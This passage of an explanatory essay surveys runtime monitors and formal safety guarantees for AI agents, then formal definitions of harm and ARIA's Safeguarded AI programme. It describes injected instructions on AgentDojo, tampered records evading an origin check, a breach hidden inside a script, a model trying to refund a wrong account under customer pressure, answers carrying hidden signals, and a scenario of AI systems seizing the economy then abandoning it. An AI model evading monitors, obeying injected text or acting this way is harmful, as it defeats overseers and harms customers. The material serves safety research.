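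The rules flagged 71.8 per cent of attacks in one collection and 70.1 per cent of successful attacks in another, AgentDojo. They also flagged 29.3 per cent of AgentDojo's harmless runs. AgentDojo's records contain no approvals, so the rule against unapproved payments flagged every payment. A list of forbidden keywords would have given the same verdicts. In the banking tasks, where legitimate customers also move money, the rules flagged 97 per cent of successful attacks and 79 per cent of harmless runs. None of the collections recorded times, so they cannot be used to test a rule such as "within 24 hours of consent".

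Where the records did contain more context, rules about the origin of data, such as where a payee's details came from, were better at separating attacks from ordinary work. But attackers can influence some of what a record contains. When the researchers tampered with the record, a simple origin check missed at least 94 per cent of the runs it would otherwise have flagged. Tying each value to the lookup that produced it fixed this without losing any detections. Kekatos and colleagues conclude that formal monitoring adds value only when the record contains a trustworthy history, and they propose twelve fields that every record should include.

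Recording more fields still doesn't show everything that happens inside a call. VIGIL missed one breach that happened inside a script. The rule required a check between writing an archive and deleting the original, but the script did both, and the record showed only that the agent had run it. Tether was designed to address this problem by observing the files that a script touches, but this requires a more complicated monitor that has to infer the meaning of low-level events.

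Song (2026), in *Agentic Behavior Engineering*, distinguishes a search that found nothing from a search that failed. If a database times out, an agent should not conclude that a hospital has no free beds. Under Song's contracts, an agent that lacks required evidence must decline to decide or pass the case to a person. An agent handling refunds should withhold the money both when it finds no approval and when the approval system is unavailable, but it should give the customer a different explanation in each case.

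### Wrong models and wrong translations

Even with a complete record, a rule can rest on a false description of a tool. Suppose that in the model of the travel contract's booking tool, a hotel never charges more than the agreed cap, but a real hotel adds a resort fee afterwards. The agent correctly proves from this model that the booking fits the budget, the Airlock accepts the proof, and the family pays €2,060. Relying on the cap is like assuming that the car ahead never brakes harder than 8 m/s², except that a company can sometimes bind a supplier to the assumption by contract.

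A description must also specify whether it concerns the past or the present. If a hotel confirms a room and later cancels, a record that it confirmed the room stays true, but a record that it is holding the room becomes false. Ciliberto and colleagues require the parties to decide which of these a field records, because proving that the hotel confirmed the room doesn't prove that the family still has it.

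The rules themselves are another source of error, especially now that language models write many of them. Dantas and colleagues cite a benchmark in which models translated ordinary descriptions into a formal planning language. Only 24.8 to 34.2 per cent of the translations had the right meaning, though planning problems may be harder to translate than short policy rules. Kamath and colleagues are more optimistic and report that leading models can translate policies into Agent-C's language. VIGIL also uses a model for translation, and some of its false alarms came from translation errors. One skill restricted bulk changes to a calendar, but the translation left out the word "bulk", so VIGIL raised a false alarm when the agent moved a single appointment.

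That mistake was at least noticeable. A translation that is too narrow raises no alarm, so the operator may assume the agent is complying. Xiao and colleagues have software translate each formula back into ordinary language for a person to review. As with the motorway rule on unnecessary braking, this helps only if the back-translation preserves the mistake. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest showing people concrete cases that the formula permits, such as a flight and a hotel in different weeks. A shop manager who cannot read temporal logic can still see that something is wrong with two $40 refunds on one approval.

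Software can find some errors in rules without human help. ContrAgent tests whether all the contracts in a library can be satisfied at once and, if they cannot, identifies the smallest groups that conflict. This catches a rule that requires a refund in a situation where another rule forbids it, but not a wrong rule that is consistent with the rest.

### Judgement, speech and standards in prose

Many policies contain terms that no predicate captures. For example, whether a hotel suits a family depends on photographs, reviews and the family itself. The travel contract lets a chosen expert decide such questions and treats the recorded answer as final. Anyone can then check whether the agent booked a hotel that the expert rated at least 7. There is no similar check on whether the rating is right, and a flattering description may have influenced the expert.

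*Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026) lets the part of a monitor that reads text return an uncertain result. In its example, an agent plans medical evacuation flights. An aircraft with protective medical markings may carry only medical loads, but the manifest's cargo field contains only the word "cargo", and ammunition is mentioned only in the written notes. Separate monitors check places, timing and text, and their combined verdict determines whether the flight may proceed. In simulations, the monitors together stopped every attack without a false alarm, while any one or two of them let a substantial share through. The verdict still depends on software that can misinterpret prose, a source of error that a speed check doesn't have.

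An agent can give dangerous advice, deceive a customer or neglect its task without making a tool call, so a monitor of tool calls would record nothing unusual. Xiao and colleagues tested ContrAgent on AgentDojo, where attackers place instructions in the material an agent reads. Contracts written without knowledge of the attacks reduced the attacks' success rate from 18 to 5.3 per cent. Of the attacks that still succeeded, 82 per cent involved no malicious tool call.

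Standards written in prose can cover such conduct. In its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, OpenAI can ask a model to be honest in every sentence it writes. OpenAI revised the document in October 2026 to rely more on the model's judgement, reasoning that more capable models need judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. This is a sensible response to the limits of detailed rules. Under a $42 refund cap, a customer with an obviously broken kettle can't get $43 back, but a model with good judgement could make an exception.

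But, as with the duty of care, no procedure settles whether a reply followed the Model Spec. A model trained on the document may also understand it and still not follow it. When Kamath and colleagues put the refund policy in Claude Sonnet 4.5's instructions, the model still tried to send a refund to the wrong account because a customer insisted. Agent-C blocked the call. A shop can use both approaches, with a prose standard for conversation and a monitor around the refund tool.

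Song combines them in one document. A business owner writes down what the agent must do, must not do and must refer to a person. Code then checks what it can, such as whether a cited policy exists, and a language model grades the rest. A result can be "indeterminate", which counts as a failure for safety rules. For quality rules, the method leaves indeterminate results out of the score and reports them separately. Song illustrates the method with constructed examples but does not test it in a controlled experiment, so its reliability is unknown.

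### Standards for software agents

Standards bodies have so far focused on how agents connect to other systems and how organisations manage the risks. The Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic introduced in 2024, gives agents a common way to call tools, and other protocols cover payments and agent-to-agent messages. Calls in a standard format are easier to monitor, but these protocols do not determine which calls are acceptable. Ciliberto and colleagues argue that designers should add enforceable commitments to them now, before the protocols become hard to change.

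The US standards agency NIST publishes a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework for governing, mapping, measuring and managing an organisation's risks. Song points out that it does not prescribe an engineering process, and it contains no rule that a monitor could apply to a list of tool calls. In February 2026 NIST announced an AI Agent Standards Initiative to make agents secure and able to work together. The security organisation OWASP publishes lists of the main threats to language-model applications and agents. Song turns each relevant threat into a test that the agent must always pass, but every company has to write its own tests. NATO's revised AI strategy calls for a shared capability to test and verify AI systems, but it does not supply the rules either.

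Software agents therefore have no counterpart to the aviation definition of "well clear", and perhaps none to IEEE's list of assumptions for cars either. A single rule of conduct for all agents would have to cover even more varied situations than those that made a general formula for driving unworkable. A standard for what the record must contain looks more achievable. Companies could keep their own refund limits and still agree that every record must show who approved a payment, when, and for which order.

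## Defining harm and safety beyond a single domain

A program can recognise a collision, an overspent budget or a missing approval in a record of events. Harm is harder to recognise because it depends on how the person would otherwise have fared, which the record doesn't show. A general rule against harm therefore needs a definition that specifies what to compare the outcome with. Researchers have proposed two formal definitions, while others have tried to avoid the concept of harm by protecting people's boundaries instead.

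### Two treatments with the same recovery rate

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, start from the most widely accepted philosophical account, under which an act harms a person if they would have been better off without it. They replace "without it" with a *default action*, which whoever asks the question has to choose. If an agent does a and the outcome is y, the harm compared with the default action ā is

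$$h(a,y)=\sum_{y^*}P(Y_{\bar a}=y^*\mid a,y)\,\max\big(0,\;U(y^*)-U(y)\big).$$

Here y* is an outcome that the default action might have produced, and U measures how good an outcome is for the person affected. The formula averages how much better off that person would have been under the default action and ignores cases where they would have been worse off. Those cases go into a matching formula for benefit.

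Their main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60 per cent of patients and has no effect on the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80 per cent and kills the other 20 per cent through an allergic reaction. For 100 patients, the results are:

| Without treatment, they would have | Patients | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovered | 50 | 50 recover | 40 recover, 10 die |
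| Died | 50 | 30 recover, 20 die | 40 recover, 10 die |
| Total | 100 | 80 recover | 80 recover |

In this example, recovery counts as 1 and death as 0, and the default is no treatment. Treatment 1 has an expected benefit of 0.3 and no expected harm, because nobody dies who would have lived without it. Treatment 2 has an expected benefit of 0.4 and an expected harm of 0.1. Benefit minus harm is 0.3 for both, so a program that maximises recoveries ranks them equally, although doctors would choose treatment 1. Richens and colleagues subtract λ times the harm from the program's score, where λ sets how strongly it avoids harm, so that the program also chooses treatment 1.

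The figure of 0.1 depends on the allergy being equally common in both halves of the table. The harm would be zero if the disease would have killed all 20 allergic patients anyway, and 0.2 if all 20 would have recovered untreated. Investigators running a clinical trial would see the same recovery rates in either case, because they cannot observe the same patient both treated and untreated. The trial results for treatment 1 are also compatible with any harm from zero to 0.2. To narrow the range, investigators need a causal model of how the disease and the drug work. A checker can therefore verify a limit on harm only relative to such a model.

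Richens and colleagues prove that training an agent with a penalty for bad outcomes cannot, in general, replace the causal model. Their result covers any score based only on the circumstances, the action and the outcome. If outcomes matter enough to the person affected, and the agent has at least two alternatives to the default, the world could change in a way that makes the best-scoring policy needlessly harmful. Retraining the agent on the same score would not help.

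They illustrate the difference with an AI assistant that manages an investment. The return averages $100, with a standard deviation of $100. The assistant can multiply the investment by up to 20, make a clever trade that adds $10 for certain, or cancel the investment and return $80. If it maximises the average return, it multiplies the investment by 20. If it penalises variance, it never makes the trade. It treats ordinary market swings as its own doing, so it changes the size of the investment or cancels it instead. If it penalises harm strongly enough, it makes the trade.

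### Harm as a cause of a bad outcome

Treatment 2 kills 20 patients, but the formula counts only 10 of them as harmed, because the disease would have killed the other 10. Philosophers call such cases *pre-emption*. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) discusses an example in which Batman dies of a heart attack a millisecond before a cannonball hits his body. The cannonball would have killed him anyway, but most people would say the heart attack harmed him.

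Beckers and colleagues propose a definition based on actual causes. An act harms a person if it meets two conditions:

- The outcome is worse for the person than a *default utility*, a level of well-being that serves as the baseline.
- There was an alternative such that doing this act instead of the alternative caused the actual outcome instead of a better one.

To test for causation, they change the act while holding some other facts as they actually were. The cannonball did not kill Batman, because a heart attack had already killed him. If the cannonball still does not kill him and the heart attack is removed, Batman lives, so the heart attack caused his death. The harm is *strict* if, in addition, the alternative would not have left the person worse off when no other facts are held fixed.

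This definition gives different numbers for the 100 patients. The default utility here is survival, and the model records what each patient died of.

| Definition | Harmed by treatment 1 | Harmed by treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Richens and colleagues, compared with no treatment | 0 | 10 |
| Beckers and colleagues, with no treatment as the only alternative | 0 | 20 |
| Beckers and colleagues, with the other treatment also available | At least 16 | 20 |

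The last row is surprising because it counts patients as harmed by a drug that did nothing to them. Of the 20 patients who die after treatment 1, 16 are not allergic to treatment 2 and would have survived on it, so the definition counts them as harmed by treatment 1 once treatment 2 is among the alternatives. Richens and colleagues object that people normally judge a medicine's harm against no treatment, not against the best possible choice for each patient.

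Richens and colleagues handle pre-emption by counting only some of the routes through which an act affects a person. Suppose Alice robs Bob a moment before Eve would have robbed him. If the calculation ignores Alice's effect on Eve, Alice harmed Bob. But they also describe two cases that have the same causal structure and opposite intuitive answers. In one, a thief takes a dollar and thereby stops a more skilled thief from taking two. In the other, someone shoots a captive to spare him death by torture. Richens and colleagues conclude that the investigator has to decide which routes count. Beckers and colleagues reply that this gives people too much freedom to tailor the result, which is a serious fault in a rule meant to settle disputes.

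The causal definition has counterexamples too. Richens and colleagues imagine a soldier drowning in a river while two enemy sharpshooters watch. The first will shoot him if his officer attempts a rescue, and the second will shoot him if the officer does not. The officer stays on the bank and the soldier is shot. If we hold fixed that the first sharpshooter never fired, a rescue would have saved the soldier, so under the causal definition the officer harmed him by staying, even though the soldier would have been shot either way.

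### Failing to help and the choice of baseline

Both definitions need a baseline to distinguish harming people from failing to help them. If Batman considers giving Robin a set of golf clubs and then keeps them, Robin is worse off than he might have been, but hardly anyone would call that harm. Neither definition counts it as harm, because Richens and colleagues make "no gift" the default action, and Beckers and colleagues set the default utility at Robin's utility without the clubs.

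The reasoning of Beckers and colleagues gives different answers in different places. It implies that a diner who leaves no tip harms the waiter in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, but not in a European country where nobody expects one. Beckers and colleagues regard this flexibility as a strength because it shows people what they disagree about.

Measuring harm against a default action can also give a different result from measuring it against a default utility. Suppose a doctor follows the guidelines and the patient has a rare, severe reaction. Beckers and colleagues point out that if following the guidelines is the default action, the treatment cannot count as harmful, because it is compared with itself. Richens and colleagues answer that the right baseline for this question is "no treatment". In another of their examples, a thief takes money from Bob and a colleague reimburses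 him. Bob ends up at his default utility, so the causal definition does not count the theft as harm unless somebody sets the default above what he started with.

The list of alternatives matters as much as the baseline. Beckers and colleagues describe an automated car that will hit a stationary vehicle in eight seconds. Its driver, Bob, is entitled to ten seconds' warning before taking over, so the car steers into the safety fence, injuring him less than the collision would have. If the only alternative was to do nothing, the car harmed Bob but did not strictly harm him. Bob says he could have steered around the vehicle if the car had alerted him at once. The harm is strict if that option goes into the model and Bob is right about his driving, but the definition does not settle either condition.

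A rule against harm depends on a rule about what people are owed. Traffic law provides one for drivers by setting right of way and safe distances, and a shop's refund policy provides one for its agent. An agent that may do anything for anyone has no such rule to draw on. Its designers would have to decide what counts as a normal tip, rescue or warning in every setting where it acts.

Scale adds two further problems. Under Beckers and colleagues' definition, deciding whether an act caused harm is computationally intractable in general, though they expect the models used in practice to be small. They also argue that when an act puts many people at risk, adding up each person's harm, weighted by its probability, is not always appropriate. *Quantifying Harm* (2022) develops their quantitative account.

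### Safety as respect for boundaries

Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, and David Dalrymple, a software engineer who works on mathematical approaches to AI safety, have explored a different starting point: the *boundary*, or interface, between an agent and everything outside it. A person's skin and senses, the walls of a house and a computer's login screen are all boundaries in this sense. Under a rule that protects boundaries, other agents may affect what is inside only through the proper channels. Applying such a rule would not require measuring anyone's well-being.

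The mathematical basis is the *Markov blanket*, a set of variables that separates the inside of a system from the outside. Let V be the state of the inside, B the state of the boundary and E the state of the surroundings. In simplified form, the boundary is intact from one moment to the next if

$$I(V_{t+1};\,E_t \mid V_t, B_t)=0.$$

I stands for *mutual information*, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The equation means that anyone who knows the present state of the inside and the boundary learns nothing more about the inside's next state by looking at the surroundings. If the value is positive, something outside has affected the inside without going through the boundary.

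This condition seems to apply equally well to people, companies and countries, without a list of what each values. However, it does not separate legitimate from illegitimate influence. The equation can hold when a burglar with a stolen key comes in through the door, when a poisoned drink goes in through the mouth, and when a lie goes in through the ears. To forbid these cases, designers would have to add rules about what may pass through each channel, and those rules would again depend on what people are owed.

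Dalrymple has imagined using boundaries in a "night watchman", an AI system that keeps the peace and does nothing else. Its goal would be to maximise the score of whichever citizen is worst off:

$$U=\min_i\,\min(-v_i,\;-s_i),$$

where v_i is how badly citizen i's boundaries have been violated and s_i is how far that citizen falls short of a basic share of natural resources. The best possible score is zero. Nobody's suffering can be outweighed by small gains to others, but the formula also has an awkward consequence. Once one person has suffered a violation of 5, violations of 4 against a million other people leave the score unchanged.

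### The deontic sufficiency hypothesis

Dalrymple's argument for this approach is that preventing catastrophe may be much easier than describing everything people value. An engineer can protect concert-goers' hearing by keeping the sound below 80 decibels, without knowing anything about music. In December 2022, Dalrymple stated the general claim as the *deontic sufficiency hypothesis*. ("Deontic" means "concerning duties".) It has three premises:

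1. There is a set of features of predicted courses of events that people can understand. Each feature scores zero when nothing is wrong and goes negative as a violation gets worse.
2. If every feature stays near zero, people can be reasonably confident that existential safety is highly probable. Existential safety means that humanity neither dies out nor permanently loses control of its future.
3. Existing or scientifically accessible technology can, with high probability, keep every feature at zero.

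In symbols, let τ be a finite predicted course of events, f₁ to fₙ the features and ε a small tolerance. The second premise is that

$$P\big(\text{existential safety}\mid f_i(\tau)\ge-\varepsilon \text{ for all } i\big)$$

is high, and the third is that some achievable plan makes the condition in the bracket very likely to hold.

Each premise can fail separately. The features that matter might be ones no person could understand. People might satisfy every feature on the list and still lose control of their future. Or the list might be so strict that no plan satisfies it, as with the rule that a car must never be in an accident. Adding features to prevent the second failure makes the third more likely. Dalrymple hopes that requiring respect for boundaries would avoid both, because everything humanity would endorse on reflection should imply that respect, and that respect should imply that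 nobody kills everyone.

Critics cite several counterexamples, including surgery, because cutting into a person is a boundary violation by any physical measure. Defenders answer that the patient consented, but they accept that consent doesn't always excuse a violation. A feature for surgery would therefore have to detect whether the patient understood the risks and was free to refuse, which can't be determined from the scalpel's movement.

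Indirect harm is a more serious problem. Suppose AI systems gradually take over the whole economy, wait until people have forgotten how to run it, and then stop maintaining it. Everyone could starve without any system crossing anyone's boundary. One reply is that the systems had in effect promised to keep working, so stopping would be a kind of theft. That may be right, but the features would then have to cover promises and dependence as well as intrusion. The night watchman's provision for natural resources would not prevent this harm, because people could have land and water and still be unable to produce food.

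A standard that covers only finite courses of events can also miss slow harm. A plan could keep every feature at zero for the two weeks it covers but leave the world in a state that leads to disaster in the third. A car's fail-safe manoeuvre avoids this problem by ending in a state that stays safe, but nobody has identified a comparable state for a society that depends on AI. Dalrymple hoped only for features that would keep people safe for a few weeks while they found a better solution.

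Some critics argue that no finite list of duties could ensure existential safety, because ethical conduct depends on weighing conflicts that nobody can list in advance. For example, killing a dictator to stop a genocide violates a boundary, and a rule that permitted it would have to weigh violations against each other. This objection is strong against a list of forbidden acts but weaker against a general condition, because one short formula can cover infinitely many cases, as the safe distance formula does for two cars. However, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues could prove that their formula prevents collisions, whereas the deontic sufficiency hypothesis is still a conjecture, and nobody has written the list of duties it refers to.

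### World model, specification and verifier

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, set out a framework into which such a list would fit. Its 17 authors include Halpern, who co-wrote the causal definition of harm. A *guaranteed safe* AI system comes with a quantitative assurance built from three parts:

- A world model describes how the system's actions affect everything relevant to safety.
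- A specification defines which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier shows that the system meets the specification relative to the world model, by a proof or a bound on the probability of failure.

The framework grades each part by how much safety it would provide. The table gives some of the grades.

| Part | Low grade | Middle grade | Top grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect | Causal models that experts have fully audited | None needed, because the specification holds in every possible world |
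| Specification | Human judges' intuitions | Hand-written rules for limited properties | A complete account of everything people might want |
| Verifier | Ad hoc tests | Tests that would cover every input if they ran forever | A proof short enough for people to read and check |

RSS combines hand-written rules for a limited property with a short proof, and its world model consists of its assumptions about braking and acceleration. One of Dalrymple and colleagues' examples is automated driving, with a Rulebook as the specification. They also give examples with much vaguer specifications, such as a household robot that must ensure "no harm comes to humans".

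The paper acknowledges that "harm" is hard to specify. Verifying that a chatbot never gives harmful advice would require a world model that predicts what people do with the advice. Requiring only that the chatbot never give advice it *believes* to be harmful would avoid this problem, but nobody has a reliable way to extract beliefs from such a system. Measurable substitutes for harm are also risky, because a capable planner may find actions that satisfy the measure but defeat its purpose. An appendix discusses a definition of harm similar to that of Beckers and colleagues.

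People are the hardest part of the world to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling them as RSS models the front driver, by specifying a set of possible actions without assigning probabilities to them, an approach called *nondeterminism*. Such a set can stay simple enough to audit, whereas an accurate model of a person would itself amount to a general AI system.

If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan proven safe for n steps is actually safe with probability at least

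$$(1-\varepsilon)^n.$$

With one step per minute and ε at 1 in 10,000, the assurance is 87 per cent for a day but only 36 per cent for a week. How ε is obtained therefore matters a great deal. In *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of 163 works, Yu warns that a model's predictive accuracy is not enough to establish safety, because errors in observation, memory or planning can also lead to unsafe decisions. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn models that programs can analyse formally, with a measurable error between the simplified model and the original. That would help determine ε where an agent can gather plenty of data, which it cannot do for catastrophes.

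### The critics and Ammann's replies

Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), argues that the framework requires models nobody can build, because physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of symbolic rules, and even if they did, a prover would lack accurate enough data about the starting conditions. Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the framework, replied to this and other criticisms in early 2025, arguing that a model can be *sound* without being exact. A claim that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be true even if nobody can predict the exact temperature, and a safety proof may need only that kind of limit.

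Ammann applies this to DNA synthesis. A checker could guarantee that a virus cannot infect people without simulating a human body. It would compare each of the virus's proteins with each protein on the surface of human cells, and reject any virus that might get in. This would also block some useful gene therapies, because conservative models usually reject some safe cases. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, considers biological proposals of this kind wildly beyond the state of the art, since biologists do not know what much of human RNA does and the calculations would require quantum chemistry. Even if the calculations were possible, the check would cover only one route to harm, because a sequence that codes for a toxin need not enter a cell the way a virus does.

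Conservative models work least well for human psychology. One critic asked Ammann how anyone could build a sound model of how people react to what an AI system tells them. If the model allows every reaction a person is physically capable of, including violence and self-harm, no message is provably safe, and the system is stuck like the boxed-in car. If the model excludes some reactions, its designers need evidence that nobody will react in those ways, however persuasive the system becomes. Ammann largely concedes the point. The approach suits domains that scientists understand well, such as electricity grids and supply chains, but is not a promising way to build a safe chatbot.

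On specifications, Ammann replies that designers can often avoid defining safety in general. They can pair a powerful controller with a simple, trusted backup, and verify only that the system stays in a state from which the backup could recover. The proof then need only cover the next couple of steps, much as the checkers based on reachable sets approve only the first part of a car's planned path. If designers can verify a plan only for a short period, they can shut the system down when that period ends unless they have verified the next plan. Both methods require a safe state to return to, which an electricity grid may have but an agent that sends messages may lack, because it cannot unsend them.

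A powerful system might also hide a signal or a trick in an otherwise correct answer. Ammann suggests requiring a proof that the answer is the only one that meets the specification. The system could then choose only between giving that answer and refusing, so it would control at most one bit of information. But few practical problems have a single correct answer, and Ammann accepts that designers may have to settle for limiting how much choice the system has.

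Hatfield-Dodds also objects that advocates point to closed, well-understood domains to argue that the approach is feasible, but to general AI systems that need guarantees soon to argue that it is important. Restricting AI to verified tools would also be uncompetitive, because companies would build general systems anyway. Ammann replies that the benefits of many narrow applications add up, and that securing critical infrastructure would limit the damage a general system could do. This is a reasonable case for verifying infrastructure, but making it means giving up the claim that the general system itself would be guaranteed safe.

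Hatfield-Dodds also argues, less persuasively, that advocates would have no reason to recommend monitoring a system while it runs if they really had a guarantee. Every guarantee here is conditional on a world model, and a monitor can detect when the condition fails, as ContrAgent does for software agents. The criticism applies better to the word "guaranteed", which makes the condition easy to forget.

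Finally, Hatfield-Dodds wanted to see a demonstration, and called the agenda "vaporware" without one.

### Demonstrations and cheap proofs

Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), was the main attempt at a demonstration. Dalrymple directed the programme, which set out in 2024 to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped that success would build a consensus that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper", a verified check on its outputs.

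ARIA has since stopped choosing a team to develop specialised machine learning for the programme and moved the £18 million earmarked for that work to tools for writing and checking formal models. In ARIA's November 2025 interview, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, Dalrymple explained that general AI models were improving faster than expected and would probably acquire the necessary skills anyway.

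ARIA then dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems and made cybersecurity the main application. According to the programme's web page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the change was made because the original plan assumed that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available, which proved false. Dalrymple became an adviser and Ammann took over as director. A funding call that closed in July 2026 invited teams to build and verify security-critical components, or to try to break them.

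In the programme's revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), Ammann adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme, which ends in late 2027, now aims to make society more resilient.

The early projects on physical systems are running to completion. One team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of the processes and is working with companies to test applications. In November 2025, Dalrymple's leading candidate for a proof of concept was a formally verified firewall to protect connections between parts of critical infrastructure, such as power grids and air traffic control. A US defence research programme set a good precedent a decade ago by showing that formal verification could make software meaningfully more secure.

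A verified firewall would be valuable, but it would not settle the dispute, because Hatfield-Dodds already welcomed verified software and denied only that it could replace work on the safety of general AI. The programme has moved towards applications that the two sides agree on. ARIA has not published a demonstration of an AI system acting among people under a proven limit on harm.

Proofs now take far less work to produce. In early 2025, Ammann cited a rise in scores from 26 to 63 per cent in one year on a standard test of automated theorem proving. AI systems have since produced machine-checked proofs of major open problems in mathematics. Engineers once needed years of specialist work to verify a small operating-system core, which was a strong objection to the whole approach. That objection is now much weaker for software, where a precise specification is often available. A proof checker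 also gives an AI system feedback that is hard to cheat, because a program must be correct in every case, not just the tested ones.

Even when AI makes proofs easy to produce, the specification or the world model can still be wrong. Ammann's thesis recognises that as AI takes over the proving, trust concentrates in the specifications and assumptions, which people still have to examine. ARIA is therefore funding tools that help people find counterexamples and hidden assumptions. AI can help write and criticise specifications too, but a system that is good at finding proofs is also good at finding plans that satisfy a careless specification in an unintended way.

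A proof adds little when the model is in doubt, as the two treatments show. If the allergy is assumed to be equally common in both groups of patients, a prover could establish in seconds that treatment 2 has an expected harm of 0.1. With different assumptions, it could prove just as quickly that the harm is zero or 0.2, and the trial results would be consistent with all three values.

The choice of baseline for measuring harm also remains open. One example specification in Ammann's thesis limits the probability of a harmful outcome relative to what would have happened if the system had done nothing. This baseline works for a new medicine, but if an AI system already runs a power grid, doing nothing could mean a blackout. An agent that abandoned the grid would then count as having caused no additional harm.
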